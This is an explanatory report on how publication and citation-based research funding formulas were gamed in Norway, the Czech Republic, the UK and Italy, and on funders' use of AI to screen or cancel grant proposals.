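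Aagaard and colleagues found no evidence that researchers split studies into thin papers, and the citation impact of Norwegian research stayed about the same. So the formula doesn't seem to have done the damage that Butler saw in Australia, but it didn't clearly improve quality either. Sivertsen notes that the percentage of work in top-level outlets later rose. Output kept growing even as the cash value of a point fell considerably, which also suggests that money was not the main motive.

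Jesper Schneider, Kaare Aagaard and Carter Bloch argued that Norway's weighted count had performed better than Australia's plain one. *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017) objects that their own evidence contradicts this, and they responded in *Reply to van den Besselaar and Sandström* (2017). Whichever side is right, comparing the two countries can't isolate the effect of the weights, because they adopted their formulas about ten years apart and under different budgets.

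Denmark copied the Norwegian model, although some of those involved saw it as the option that "would cause the least damage". The Technical University of Denmark complained that it lost money because the formula rewarded publication volume, while the university's strength was citations. Schneider tested the complaint on science and technology publications from 2009 and found that the university would have gained more under a citation formula, but was also the biggest winner under the existing one.

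Norway stopped using publication points to fund universities in 2025, but still uses them to fund hospitals and independent research institutes, according to Kanalregisteret's *Academic publishing is no longer part of the funding of higher education* (2024). Universities still have to report their publications.

Researchers can now test the formula's effect better than they could when it was introduced, by comparing universities, which lost the incentive, with hospitals and institutes, which kept it, using data from one national system. If output falls only in universities, the formula probably mattered. The University of Bergen's *Vitenskapelige publikasjoner ved UiB* (2025) reports a provisional 3% fall in Bergen's publications for 2024 and a 2% rise at the top level. These figures are weak evidence because they cover one university for one year, and researchers had started many of those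 papers while publication points still earned funding.

### The Czech "coffee grinder"

The Czech Republic applied a points formula to all state-funded research organisations, including universities. People called it the coffee grinder because it worked mechanically. Technopolis says that the formula suffered from gaming, produced erratic results and gave no guidance on how to improve. Technopolis was promoting a replacement, so its assessment is not neutral.

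At least one kind of gaming, publishing in predatory journals, was small in scale in the Czech Republic. IDEA at CERGE-EI's *Predatory journals in Scopus* (2017) counted Czech work in journals suspected of charging authors while doing little real review. The number of such documents more than doubled between 2010 and 2015, but they still made up just over 1% of the country's total. They earned their institutions tens of millions of koruna a year, or a few thousandths of the overall budget. IDEA concluded that this was not an urgent problem for the system as a whole.

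The choice of journal also mattered far more under this formula than under Norway's. From 2013, an article in Scopus, another large database, received between 10 and 305 points, depending on the journal's citation standing in its field.

An international audit criticised the Czech points system in 2012. Technopolis says the system was put on hold, but points continued to affect funding for several years while the government added expert review of selected work. Expert review has been central since 2017. Under the current rules, according to the Research on Research Institute's *Czech Republic*, an organisation receives written feedback and a grade from A to D that determines its share of core funding.

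Jurajda's *Reforming Science Evaluation and Funding when Starting from a Low Performance Level* describes two major reforms of Czech institutional funding within a decade, both while total research funding was growing. More money could have produced more papers under any rules, so Czech output from those years can't show the formula's effect.

### Choosing whom to submit

A university can also raise its score by changing what it reports. In the UK's 2008 and 2014 assessments, universities chose which of their eligible researchers to submit. If a department has ten researchers whose work deserves 3.5 stars and ten whose work deserves 2.5, it averages 3 by submitting everyone and 3.5 by submitting only the stronger ten. Submitting fewer people reduces its volume, which also counts towards funding, but moves it up any league table based on averages. By 2014, work below three stars earned no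 funding in England, so universities there could often leave out their weakest researchers without losing money.

A government review led by the economist Nicholas Stern recommended in 2016 that universities submit all their active researchers. The 2021 REF required them to submit everyone with significant responsibility for research. That rule probably explains most of the 46% rise in the number of staff submitted between the 2014 and 2021 REFs, because the academic workforce grew much more slowly.

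The 2021 rules gave universities less choice over which researchers to submit but more over which papers. In 2014 a researcher normally had to supply four outputs. In 2021 a department needed an average of 2.5 per full-time post, and one was enough from any individual. As a result, universities submitted slightly fewer outputs in 2021 than in 2014, even though they submitted more staff. The share of outputs rated four stars rose from 22% to 36%. Research may have improved, but a person's best two or three papers will usually be better on average than their best four, so any improvement can't be measured by comparing these shares.

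The 2021 rule also gave universities a new way to leave people out, by moving lecturers with few publications to teaching-only contracts. These contracts became more common before the 2021 deadline, but student numbers were also rising, which gave universities a reason to hire more teachers regardless of the rule.

The same problem affects studies that try to infer behaviour from what universities submit. An analysis of about 400,000 outputs from the 2008 and 2014 exercises found that 35% more had appeared in the year before the deadline than in the year after. Researchers may have rushed to publish, but a historian who publishes one article a year for six years and submits the latest four will produce the same pattern without rushing. A reply in Times Higher Education made this objection, that submitted articles don't reflect total output, and found the study's evidence on total output much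 less compelling. The pattern was also stronger in departments that relied less on REF money, which weakens the case that the money caused it.

### Borrowed affiliations

In late 2018 University College London began a year of work on a policy for using metrics responsibly. A week earlier it had celebrated having 41 staff on an annual list of highly cited researchers from Clarivate, the company behind Web of Science, and pointed out that Imperial College had only 29. Research Professional News compared doing both to riding two horses at once.

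The number of researchers a university has on the list makes up 20% of its score in the Shanghai ranking of world universities. A university can raise that number by recruiting highly cited researchers, or by paying them to name it as an affiliation while they work elsewhere. The journal *Science* reported in 2011 that King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia was offering well-paid part-time posts to highly cited scientists abroad and asking them to add the university to their entry on the list. The Shanghai ranking later stopped counting second affiliations. In 2023 the newspaper *El País* reported that Saudi universities were paying scientists in Spain to name a Saudi university as their main employer.

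Some of these posts may lead to real joint work. But where a scientist's laboratory, colleagues and projects all stay in Spain, the Saudi university gains only from how the affiliation is reported. Seeing this doesn't require a comparison group, but only a contract or an admission would show why the scientist changed the listed affiliation.

Clarivate's best-known response addressed suspicious citations. It kept more than 1,000 researchers off its 2023 list because of signs such as extreme output or unusual citation patterns. It also left out mathematics, where papers get so few citations that a small group of authors can get onto the list by citing one another. Neither step would detect a scientist who earned citations honestly but was paid to list an affiliation.

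National formulas can reward second affiliations too. Under Norway's square-root rule, a sole author who names one university earns it 1 point for an ordinary article. If the author names two, each has half the author shares and gets about 0.71 points, so the total rises by 41% to 1.41 with no extra research. Many academics hold two genuine posts, and Norway presumably wanted to encourage institutions to cooperate, but the formula awards the same points when the second affiliation exists only on paper.

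Lokman Meho's 2025 preprint *Gaming the Metrics?* looked for warning signs across whole universities. It picked out institutions whose output had grown extremely fast while their own staff were first or corresponding author on a shrinking share of the papers. Bought affiliations would produce that pattern, but so would rapid growth in international collaboration. Investigators can use Meho's method to decide where to look, but because the study selected universities for their unusual figures, it can't show that a ranking caused the growth.

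### Australia and New Zealand end their assessments

Australia stopped relying on raw counts and introduced Excellence in Research for Australia, in which expert committees graded each field at each university, using citation data in some subjects. It ran four times between 2010 and 2018, and little funding depended on the results. In 2022 the education minister, Jason Clare, stopped preparations for the next round because of the workload and asked for a plan for a more data-driven exercise with expert input. In 2023 an independent review of the Australian Research Council recommended ending the assessment permanently. The review also advised against a metrics-based replacement, on the grounds that metrics could be biased or flawed without expert interpretation. The government agreed to end the assessment.

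New Zealand's Performance-Based Research Fund relied on panels that graded the portfolios of individual researchers, and critics complained about the workload. The New Zealand Initiative's *The PBRF challenge* calls this evaluation "back-breaking" and proposes a formula based on research degrees completed, outside income, the scale of an institution's research and a few case studies of its impact. In 2024 the government cancelled the evaluation round due in 2026.

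In 2014, British universities gained from a high average score, which gave them a reason to leave out weak researchers. Paying for scale would reverse this incentive by giving them a reason to describe as many of their staff as possible as researchers.

One advantage of individual grades for studying the fund's effects was that they allowed *Taking Stock and Looking Forward* (2022) to separate improvement by researchers who stayed at the same university from improvement through staff turnover. If a university's average rises because it hires a leading researcher from another university in the country, the country gains nothing, but a rise among the people who stayed may mean better research. Without another round of individual grades, nobody can repeat that comparison for the years since 2018.

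## How researchers responded to citation thresholds

A researcher who clears a citation threshold gets the whole benefit, which may be a permanent job, whereas a university spreads the money it gains from a publication formula over hundreds of staff. Italy is the best-studied case because, from 2012, it applied citation thresholds to nearly every scientist who wanted a professorship there.

### The Italian habilitation

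A 2010 Italian law created the national scientific habilitation, a qualification required to compete for posts as associate or full professor. It was partly a response to favouritism in appointments, which earlier governments had repeatedly tried and mostly failed to stop. The first round, in 2012, drew 59,148 applications, according to *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli, 2021).

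The system divided academic work into 184 fields. In 109 of them, mostly in science, medicine and engineering, the three indicators were the number of journal articles, the number of citations and the h-index. Candidates had to clear the threshold on two of the three. The h-index also depends on citations, so nobody could qualify on articles alone. In the other 75 fields, including law, economics and most of the humanities, the indicators covered books and articles in approved journals, and citations did not count.

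In 2012 the thresholds were the medians for professors already at the rank sought, so a candidate for full professor had to outscore half the existing full professors. ANVUR, the national evaluation agency, had argued that fixed numbers would not suit every field and would freeze standards at their current level. Later decrees still set the thresholds field by field. The table compares the citation thresholds for four branches of mathematics in *D.M. 29 luglio 2016, n. 602* (2016) and *D.M. 8 agosto 2018, n. 589* (2018). Citations are counted over 15 years for full professors and ten for associate professors.

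| Field | Full professor, 2016 | Full professor, 2018 | Associate professor, 2016 | Associate professor, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical logic | 48 | 24 | 36 | 18 |
| Geometry and algebra | 29 | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Analysis and probability | 83 | 84 | 40 | 56 |
| Mathematical physics | 120 | 125 | 45 | 85 |

A mathematical physicist with 60 citations would have met the citation threshold for associate professor in 2016 but not in 2018. That candidate could still have qualified on number of articles and h-index.

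A committee of five then judged everyone who cleared enough thresholds. Francaviglia (2016) notes that the law required a reasoned judgement based on the candidate's qualifications and publications. The committee had no such discretion over candidates who cleared too few thresholds, apart from some exceptions in the first round. ANVUR took its counts from Scopus and Web of Science, and included self-citations.

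### What two citations can do

Suppose a chemist has ten papers with 40, 31, 22, 18, 15, 13, 12, 11, 9 and 9 citations. The chemist's h-index is 9, because all ten papers have at least nine citations but only eight have at least ten. The chemist then publishes another paper that cites the last two, which brings each of them to ten citations and raises the h-index to 10. These two self-citations increase the total number of citations by about 1%, from 180 to 182, but increase the h-index by 11%.

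Raising the h-index to 11 takes more citations, because it requires 11 papers with at least 11 citations each. The two papers with ten citations need one more each and the new paper needs 11, for a total of 13. Self-citation can therefore easily add a point for some researchers but is nearly useless for others with a similar record.

Citing the two papers may also be proper. Researchers build on their own results, and leaving out an earlier paper can look like an attempt to pass off old work as new. Abramo and colleagues define a self-citation as illegitimate when the cited paper contributes nothing real to the new one. No database records whether a cited paper made a real contribution, so the studies look for changes in the rate of self-citation.

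### Who cited themselves more

Several studies found that self-citation rose. *The practice of self-citations* (Peroni and colleagues, 2019) reported a clear upward trend in papers by people who had applied in the first round. Scarpa, Bianco and Tagliafico (2018) found a marked increase among 7,151 engineering professors. But a rising trend could have other causes, such as researchers having more of their own papers to cite as their careers progress.

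*Using citation metrics as part of academic recruitment decisions* (Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues, 2018) followed 886 scientists from 2002 to 2014. Citations counted towards habilitation in genetics, psychiatry and managerial engineering, but not in applied economics, where the study found no significant increase in self-citation. In managerial engineering, self-citations per article rose between 2011 and 2014 by 179% for assistant professors, 91% for associate professors and 43% for full professors, who could not be promoted further. In the three fields where citations counted, self-citation also rose more steeply among scientists whom others cited relatively little.

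The 179% increase looks large because the starting point was low. Self-citations rose by 0.85 per article, from about half a self-citation. Assistant professors in psychiatry added more (1.88 per article), although their percentage increase was only 73%. A single comparison field is also weak evidence for conclusions about the whole country.

Abramo and colleagues studied far more people, 15,037 professors in fields where citations counted. They adjusted for how many earlier papers each professor could cite, how specialised the professor was, the number of co-authors and other differences. Self-citations per paper rose by 9.5% between 2008–2012 and 2013–2017, with a visible jump in 2013, the first full year after the rules came out. Without the adjustments, the average increase was 20.9%, so these differences accounted for more than half of it.

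The increase varied with what people had to gain. This table is derived from their estimates, with full professors' rate before 2013 set at 1.

| Position after the 2012 round | Before 2013 | From 2013 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant or associate professor, not habilitated | 0.88 | 1.02 | 15.0% |
| Full professor | 1.00 | 1.10 | 9.9% |
| Assistant professor, habilitated | 1.13 | 1.18 | 4.2% |
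| Associate professor, habilitated | 1.10 | 1.14 | 3.3% |

Self-citation rose most among researchers who still needed the qualification and least among associate professors already qualified for the top rank, as one would expect if the thresholds were the cause. However, the group with the largest rise still self-cited the least afterwards. Some of the difference may also be a statistical artefact. The 2012 thresholds counted self-citations, so the people who passed probably included some whose self-citation had been unusually high and would have fallen anyway.

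The rise in self-citation among full professors is harder to explain, because they had no promotion to seek, though they did have to clear thresholds to sit on the committees. Perhaps their younger co-authors chose some of the references, or self-citation was rising everywhere. Abramo and colleagues had no comparison group outside the citation-based fields that could distinguish between these explanations.

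About 41% of the professors didn't increase their self-citation at all, and only 22 out of 14,259 had an extreme increase. The typical effect on a candidate's chances also looks small. In mathematics and computer science, self-citations per paper rose from 1.01 to 1.19 before any adjustment. At that rate, a geometer with five papers, the 2018 minimum for associate professor, would gain about one citation, which is small against a threshold of 20 but would matter to a candidate with 19.

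The study may understate what the most ambitious candidates did, because it included only people who held university posts in every year from 2001 to 2017. This excludes young researchers who were looking for a first post in 2013 and arguably had the most to gain.

### Citation clubs and the national figures

Counting self-citations also misses citation clubs, in which researchers cite one another's work to raise their scores. If the members never publish together, their self-citation rates look normal.

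In *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019) used a single measure, which they called inwardness, to capture both practices. Inwardness is the percentage of a country's citations that come from papers with at least one author in that country. They used Scopus data for 2000 to 2016 to compare Italy with the other ten members of the G10, a group of eleven rich countries.

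| Country | Change in inwardness, 2000–2008 | Change in inwardness, 2008–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | +1.82 points | +8.29 points |
| Germany | +1.69 | +5.47 |
| United Kingdom | +1.45 | +4.40 |
| France | +1.57 | +2.68 |
| Average of all eleven | +1.24 | +3.98 |

Until 2009 Italy's inwardness rose in step with that of Germany, France and the UK. It then rose faster, reaching 30.7% in 2016, second only to the United States. (The paper's abstract ranks Italy first, which contradicts its results.) Italy had the largest increase in 23 of 27 fields. Baccini and colleagues concluded that the most likely cause was widespread strategic citing, through both self-citation and citation clubs.

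The average in the table includes Italy. The other ten countries gained 3.55 points on average, and the same gain would have taken Italy to about 26.0%. Reaching 30.7% would take about 26% more citations of Italian work by Italian papers, assuming that citations from abroad stayed the same. The 9.5% rise in self-citation that Abramo and colleagues found would not be enough, even if every Italian citation of Italian work had been a self-citation. Younger researchers missing from their data may account for some of the gap. If they don't account for enough of it, either the clubs were very active or something besides gaming contributed.

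### Rival explanations

International co-authorship can raise a country's inwardness. If an Italian and a French researcher write a paper together, a later citation from any French paper counts as a citation from inside Italy, because the two papers share a country. But Italy's rate of international collaboration stayed low and showed no unusual increase, so collaboration doesn't explain Italy's inwardness.

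Baccini and colleagues also considered whether Italian researchers had narrowed their interests to topics that mainly other Italians studied. They had no direct evidence against this, but thought it implausible that researchers in so many fields would have done so at the same time and only in Italy. That seems right, but they argue by elimination, so their conclusion depends on having considered every plausible explanation.

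The list omits database coverage. If Scopus added many journals in which Italians publish and cite one another, inwardness would rise without anyone behaving differently. Growth in Italian output would have a similar effect, since more Italian papers would be citing Italian work. Both problems affect the studies of individual professors less because those studies measure self-citations per paper.

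The results by field are the hardest to explain by gaming. Italy had the largest increase in economics, the social sciences and the humanities, where the habilitation didn't reward citations, but not in physics, where candidates faced citation thresholds. Baccini and colleagues warn that Scopus covers Italian humanities and social science poorly, so those figures may mean little. However, new coverage could itself change them. Abramo and colleagues similarly object that the measure includes fields and researchers with no stake in the thresholds.

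The timing also fits only loosely, because the acceleration began around 2010 and the rules came out in June 2012. Baccini and colleagues answer that a citation counts towards the year the cited paper was published, so a researcher who began self-citing in 2013 would mostly have raised the figures for papers from a few years earlier. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the exact date of the break less useful as evidence.

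Michele Ciavarella and Pietro D'Antuono, engineers at the Politecnico di Bari, disputed that self-citation was a general problem. *The false myth of the rise in self-citations* (2019), their paper on the world's 100,000 most-cited scientists, found that Italians were somewhat more likely to belong to the small group who cite themselves more than others cite them, though they were not sure the difference was statistically significant. Their paper *The real reasons behind Italy's rise in scientific citations* (2019) reports no substantial change in self-citation among the elite and suggests that young researchers seeking the habilitation caused any rise. Famous scientists clear the thresholds easily, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what candidates a few citations short will do. Both sides' findings are consistent with the earlier prediction that gaming should cluster near the threshold.

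Together, the studies show fairly clearly that the thresholds increased self-citation and that researchers with the most to gain responded more. The average effect was probably modest. The evidence for citation clubs on a national scale is much weaker, because none of these studies observed one.

### Whether research improved as well

Italy's citation impact overtook that of the United States in 2012, even though the government had cut research funding. *The Italian miracle is an illusion* (Baccini, Petrovich and De Nicolao, 2019) calls the improvement "in essence, a mirage". The paper's own inwardness figures support a weaker claim, because the extra Italian citations calculated above would raise the country's total by only about 7%. That could move Italy past a close rival in a ranking, but it couldn't produce a large improvement. Citations from abroad per Italian paper would be a better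 test, since Italian citation clubs can't directly supply them.

Even that test would be imperfect, because gaming could produce citations that look independent. Abramo and colleagues cite an estimate by Fowler and Aksnes that each self-citation leads to about one extra citation from other people after a year and three after five years, presumably because it advertises the paper. But more active researchers may attract more of both kinds of citation, in which case self-citation causes less of the increase.

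Ciavarella and D'Antuono point out that the number of Italians among the 100,000 most-cited scientists is about 11.5% higher when the list is based on 2017 alone instead of whole careers. Their data allowed them to exclude self-citations. Japan's number is 20% lower in the same comparison. But many things besides the habilitation changed over those careers, including competition from China and India.

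The thresholds seem to have kept some people from being promoted. Abramo and D'Angelo (2020) found a sharp fall in promotions of professors who published little or nothing. A minimum number of articles would cause that almost automatically, so the finding shows that the filter worked but doesn't show that it improved anyone's research. The fall still counts in the system's favour, given how the old competitions had worked.

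### From strategy to fraud

Researchers who cite their own relevant papers more conscientiously break no rule. Adding irrelevant ones is slightly dishonest, and Seeber and colleagues note that nobody punished it. Reviewers who make authors cite their work as a condition of approval are abusing a position of trust. Citation clubs fall somewhere in between, since colleagues in a small field may cite one another constantly for good reasons.

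A funder that uses published self-citation rates to look for cheats could accuse the wrong person. Abramo and colleagues describe an Italian researcher whose self-citation rate was 92% in a published database. The database counted any citation in which the two papers shared an author. When Abramo and colleagues counted only the citations she had made to her own papers, the rate was below 25%. Most of the rest came from a prolific co-author who often cited his or her own work.

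Buying citations is fraud. For *Citation manipulation through citation mills and pre-print servers* (2025), Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi tested the market for citations by inventing a scientist. They had ChatGPT write 20 papers, each citing the other 19, and posted them online. Google Scholar, a free search engine that counts citations, credited the invented scientist with 380 citations, which gives an h-index of 19. The team then bought 50 more citations from a seller for $300.

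That profile had enough citations and a high enough h-index to meet the 2018 thresholds for a full professor of numerical analysis, which were 160 and 7. It would still have failed in Italy, which takes its counts from Scopus and Web of Science, because they don't count papers that are only posted online. A seller who can place papers in indexed journals can get around this. The experiment shows that citations can be bought cheaply, but not how many candidates for promotion buy them.

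### Reforms in China, Indonesia and Italy

Chinese universities used a different incentive, paying researchers for each paper. Wei Quan, Bikun Chen and Fei Shu collected the reward policies of 100 universities for *Publish or impoverish* (2017) and found that a paper in *Nature* or *Science* earned its author an average of almost $44,000 in 2016. Unlike a threshold, a cash reward also tempts researchers who have already reached the top rank.

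In February 2020 China's education and science ministries told universities to stop paying by the paper and to stop relying directly on counts of papers in the Science Citation Index. Assessors were to concentrate on a few representative works instead. China's output in international databases kept growing, but research spending was growing too, and fewer rewards for quantity might have improved the papers without reducing their number, so the growth doesn't show that the reform failed. A simple before-and-after comparison is nearly worthless because the pandemic began at almost the same time.

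In 2017, Indonesia's research ministry launched SINTA, an online index that scores and ranks individual researchers by their publications and citations. Within two years, *Science* reported complaints that some top-ranked researchers had reached their positions through excessive self-citation, citation networks and large numbers of papers in weak outlets. Later versions of the score also include outputs such as books and patents. This reduces the reward for inflating any one measure, but it gives researchers more measures to inflate and the ministry more to check.

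Italy is abolishing the habilitation. Under Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Legge 16 luglio 2026, n. 129* (2026), candidates will declare that they meet minimum requirements for their field, and the university's selection committee will verify this. For most professorships the committee will have five members, four of them drawn by lot from outside the university. It will assess 10 to 15 publications and discuss their contents with the candidates, which should make it harder to succeed on citation counts alone.

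The law leaves the requirements to a ministerial decree, but they must take account of teaching, competitive research projects and minimum indicators of the quantity, continuity and timing of publications. Citations aren't on that list, but the law doesn't rule them out. Ciavarella, who defended Italy's record in 2019, now criticises numerical thresholds. Ciavarella and Cacucciolo (2026), in *Reclutamento universitario*, support the direction of the reform but argue that it remains mainly bibliometric. They reported on 4 November that the implementing decrees were late. Until the government issues the decrees on requirements and committees, the old rules remain in force.

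## Grants rejected or cancelled with the help of AI

Italian candidates could compare their own figures with a published threshold before they applied. Applicants whose proposals go through an AI screen usually have no similar check, and some may never learn that AI was involved. Public knowledge of these screens therefore depends on someone disclosing or challenging their use. Complaints from academics drew attention to CRANE, a British cybersecurity research network that let AI reject proposals. The "la Caixa" Foundation published figures on its own screening, and a lawsuit revealed how US officials had used ChatGPT to end humanities grants. A funder whose use of AI upset nobody, or whose mistakes nobody noticed, would probably not reach the news or the courts.

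### Half the proposals in a cybersecurity call

CRANE is funded by EPSRC, which is part of UKRI, and passes on some of its money in small grants. In June 2026 it offered about £580,000 for projects lasting up to nine months. Each grant could be up to £50,000, so there was enough money for at least 11 projects. Applications closed on 31 July and CRANE expected to announce the results by 11 September, which left six weeks to assess them.

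Two weeks after that date, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half of the proposals before any person read them.

CRANE had given applicants some warning. In the call document, CRANE (2026) said that it might use AI tools "in initial assessment of proposals", that reviewers would be accountable within CRANE for their reviews, and that the award panel would make the final ranking decisions. On a slide in a June talk, CRANE (2026) said only that AI might be used in evaluation, "subject to institutional limitations".

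CRANE could argue that this wording covered what it did, because a panel can make every ranking decision even if a machine has already removed some of the proposals. But the call document also said that reviewers and panel members would assess applications against seven criteria, including novelty and value for money, and it didn't limit this to applications that passed a first sort. Most applicants would probably have expected a person to read their proposal. The promise about accountable reviewers also did nothing for applicants whose proposals never reached a reviewer.

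It wasn't obvious who should answer for the result. Academics at several universities run CRANE under a principal investigator at Oxford, and an independent steering group that includes an EPSRC manager oversees them. Much of the criticism fell on UKRI, which had announced changes to its own grant assessment that month. The call document suggested research on how to keep "meaningful human control" when people work with AI, among other topics, but it describes no appeal procedure.

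Little published evidence supported a cut of this size. Thelwall and colleagues released their test on UKRI applications on 21 September, after CRANE's results were due, and wrote that nobody had yet published research on how accurately language models score contemporary grants. The triage they considered would remove only the weakest proposals, not half of them. Another UKRI-funded project, described in KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat*, was to test AI triage on past funded and unfunded applications, but its results were not due until October.

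A cut this large could remove many strong applications. If CRANE's tool agreed with expert reviewers only as well as Gemma did in the UKRI test (a correlation of 0.26), and scores followed a bell curve, rejecting the lower half would remove about 35% of the applications that reviewers would have placed in their top fifth. Rejecting half at random would remove 50%. CRANE may have used a much better model, but even with a correlation of 0.6, the loss would be about 16%.

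On 5 October, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE had promised to redo the review of all applications. Including the half that had passed the screen puts everyone back on equal terms, but those applicants have to compete again. Projects were supposed to start between October and December and finish by June 2027, so a long second review would leave less time for the research. CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page lists the call only as closed.

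The second review could show how good the triage was, provided the new reviewers don't know which proposals the AI rejected. If CRANE makes 12 awards and the AI's choices were no better than chance, about six of the winners should come from the rejected half. At a correlation of 0.26, about four should. Twelve awards are too few to distinguish these cases reliably, so it would be better to compare the new scores of all the proposals in both halves. CRANE has said it will keep a record of its decision-making until 2030, but it would need to publish the comparison for other funders to learn from it.

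### How the "la Caixa" Foundation screens proposals

The "la Caixa" Foundation tested its system on a real competition before using it to reject applicants, which CRANE apparently did not do. The foundation's health research programme awards grants of up to €1 million to biomedical projects in Spain and Portugal. It funds around 5% of the 500 to 700 applications it receives each year. According to *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, the foundation turned to AI partly because reviewers complained that they were often sent immature proposals.

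Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) describe the system and its trial in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*. They all worked for the foundation or for one of the two firms that helped develop the system, but they do report some results that are unfavorable to it.

The system uses three language models designed for biomedical text. The developers trained them on the full text of past proposals and on the scores, from 1 to 8, that peer reviewers had given. They left out personal information and details of the applicants' organisations. Each model sorts a new proposal into one of three classes. In 2023 the bottom class covered scores below 5.54 and the top class covered scores above 6.19. The system flags a proposal for removal only if all three models put it in the bottom class.

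This rule makes unfair rejections less likely, but the models probably share some errors because two are versions of BioLinkBERT and all three were trained on the same reviewers' scores. Before the trial, the foundation checked its past decisions for bias by gender and geography and found no evidence of systematic bias.

Two people then check each flagged proposal. They have served on the programme's selection committees, so they know what usually wins. If either has a reasonable doubt about removing a proposal, it goes to peer review as usual.

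In 2022 the foundation ran this process alongside its normal selection without letting it affect the outcome. The screen took effect in 2023. The table combines figures from Carbonell Cortés and colleagues with 2025 figures from *When AI rejects your grant proposal*.

| Round | Applications | Flagged by the models | Put back by people | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial only) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 | 16% |
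| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 | 13% |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 | 11% |

Only one of the 116 proposals flagged in the trial won a grant in the real competition. At a success rate of 5%, about six of 116 ordinary proposals would have won, so the models were picking out weaker proposals. But both human checkers had agreed to remove the one that won, so the foundation goes too far when it says, in a comment quoted in *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, that the removed proposals "have no chance of being finally selected".

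### Whether the human check works

The human checkers put back 65 flagged proposals in 2022 and 2023, but only one reached the interview stage and none won funding. They did not put back the one flagged proposal known to have deserved it, judging by the final decision. These figures only weakly support the claim by Carbonell Cortés and colleagues that the results highlight how important the checkers are in rescuing wrongly flagged proposals.

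The foundation also tested the checkers by including 13 proposals that none of the models had flagged, and told them that some unflagged proposals were in their pile. They agreed to discard one of these, which later won a grant. Both winners that the checkers missed, this one and one that the models had flagged, were unlike the projects that normally succeed in the programme. The peer reviewers had also disagreed about the flagged one, because some thought its impact would be too local. Two cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they suggest that even experienced people find it hard to spot an unusual winner in a quick check.

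One explanation is that the checkers trusted the algorithm too much. At a workshop after the trial, they said that knowing an algorithm had flagged a proposal could prejudice them against it, and discussed whether they should be told. The foundation decided to keep telling them because otherwise, it argued, they would have to review each proposal in full and the process would save no work. It would instead remind them that wrongly removing a good proposal does more harm than sending a poor one to peer review. People put back 26% of flagged proposals in the trial, 36% in 2023 and 38% in 2025. They may have become more willing to overrule the models, but the models also changed between rounds and may have flagged more borderline proposals.

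Excessive trust in the models can't fully explain the mistake over the unflagged winner, because the models had not recommended removing it, although the checkers may have assumed they had.

The checkers also asked what criteria the models used. The models have no criteria and only look for statistical similarities between a new proposal and earlier ones. The foundation warned that they might therefore flag a proposal because it is unusually innovative. The developers have tried to make the results easier to interpret by running the models on each section separately, and then on the whole text with one section left out. If the predicted quality rises when the ethics section is removed, for example, that section was lowering it. An applicant can then see which section is the problem, but not what is wrong with it. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues call the lack of good explanations the system's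 major limitation.

Some of the checkers doubted that the screen was worth having, since it removed so few proposals, and suggested a lottery among the applications that pass the first stage. The foundation replied that even a small reduction helps its reviewers, and that about 30% of the proposals reaching peer review were still immature, so a lottery might fund some of them. It also values its interview panels, which in 2020 moved projects by an average of almost four places out of 12 from their ranking in the remote reviews.

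The 2022 trial is the only direct test of how many good projects the screen rejects. Since then, the removed proposals have not gone to peer review, so nobody knows which would have won. The foundation retrains the models every year, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect the removed proposals to serve as new examples of the bottom class. If the models wrongly reject an unusual kind of project and the checkers agree, next year's models could become more likely to reject similar projects. Sending a small random sample of the removed proposals to peer review each year would help to detect such mistakes with little extra reviewing.

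The foundation also concluded that it could not extend the screen to its innovation programme, because there were too few past proposals and their structure and the evaluation criteria varied too much. CRANE's call looks even less suitable. It was the main call of the network's first phase, so there can't have been many earlier decisions to test a tool on, and applicants could write in any format, with limits ranging from 1,500 to 4,000 words. A general-purpose language model can score proposals without being trained on past decisions, but a funder still needs some to check whether the scores are any good.

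### Appeals and later bans

The "la Caixa" Foundation tells applicants more about its screening than CRANE did. Its *Rules for Participation CaixaResearch Health Call 2025* explain that an AI model flags proposals with a very low probability of selection and that two experts decide whether to dismiss them. The rules also refer applicants to the paper by Carbonell Cortés and colleagues.

That paper recommends an appeal procedure, arguing that the human checkers carry out only a superficial evaluation and have an incentive to agree with the algorithm. The rules for 2025, published at about the same time, state that "No redress or appeal procedure will be admitted." An applicant can therefore read about the system's weaknesses but can't use them to challenge a decision under the foundation's rules.

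Being screened out now also has more serious consequences. Under the 2025 rules, researchers whose proposals were dismissed at this stage could apply again the following year, whereas those whose proposals went to peer review and scored below 5.50 could not lead a bid in the next round. The "la Caixa" Foundation's *CaixaResearch Health Call* (2026), which covers the 2027 round, extends this ban to people whose proposals were rejected in the 2026 content check. According to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants, that check combined algorithmic analysis with review by two people. Anyone rejected at the same stage in 2027 cannot lead a bid in the following round. The ban also applies to the principal investigators at partner organisations, who may not have written most of the proposal.

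If the screen works, the proposals it removes are at least as weak as those that get low scores from reviewers, so it would be odd to let only the screened-out applicants try again. But the evidence against their proposals is thinner. Three or four specialists fully assess a proposal before it fails peer review, whereas one that fails the screen has had only a brief look from two people who knew that it was probably flagged. A researcher whose proposal was screened out by mistake used to lose one round and can now lose two, with no way to appeal to the foundation against either loss.

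### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

CRANE and the "la Caixa" Foundation used AI to decide which proposals deserved further consideration, while officials in the United States used it to decide which existing grants to end. In April 2025 the government ended more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds work such as historical research, museum exhibitions and documentary films. The grants were worth over $100 million, and many recipients were partway through their projects.

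Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body the Trump administration had set up to cut spending, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the grants and asked whether each one related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). They asked for a yes or no with a brief explanation, and did not define DEI.

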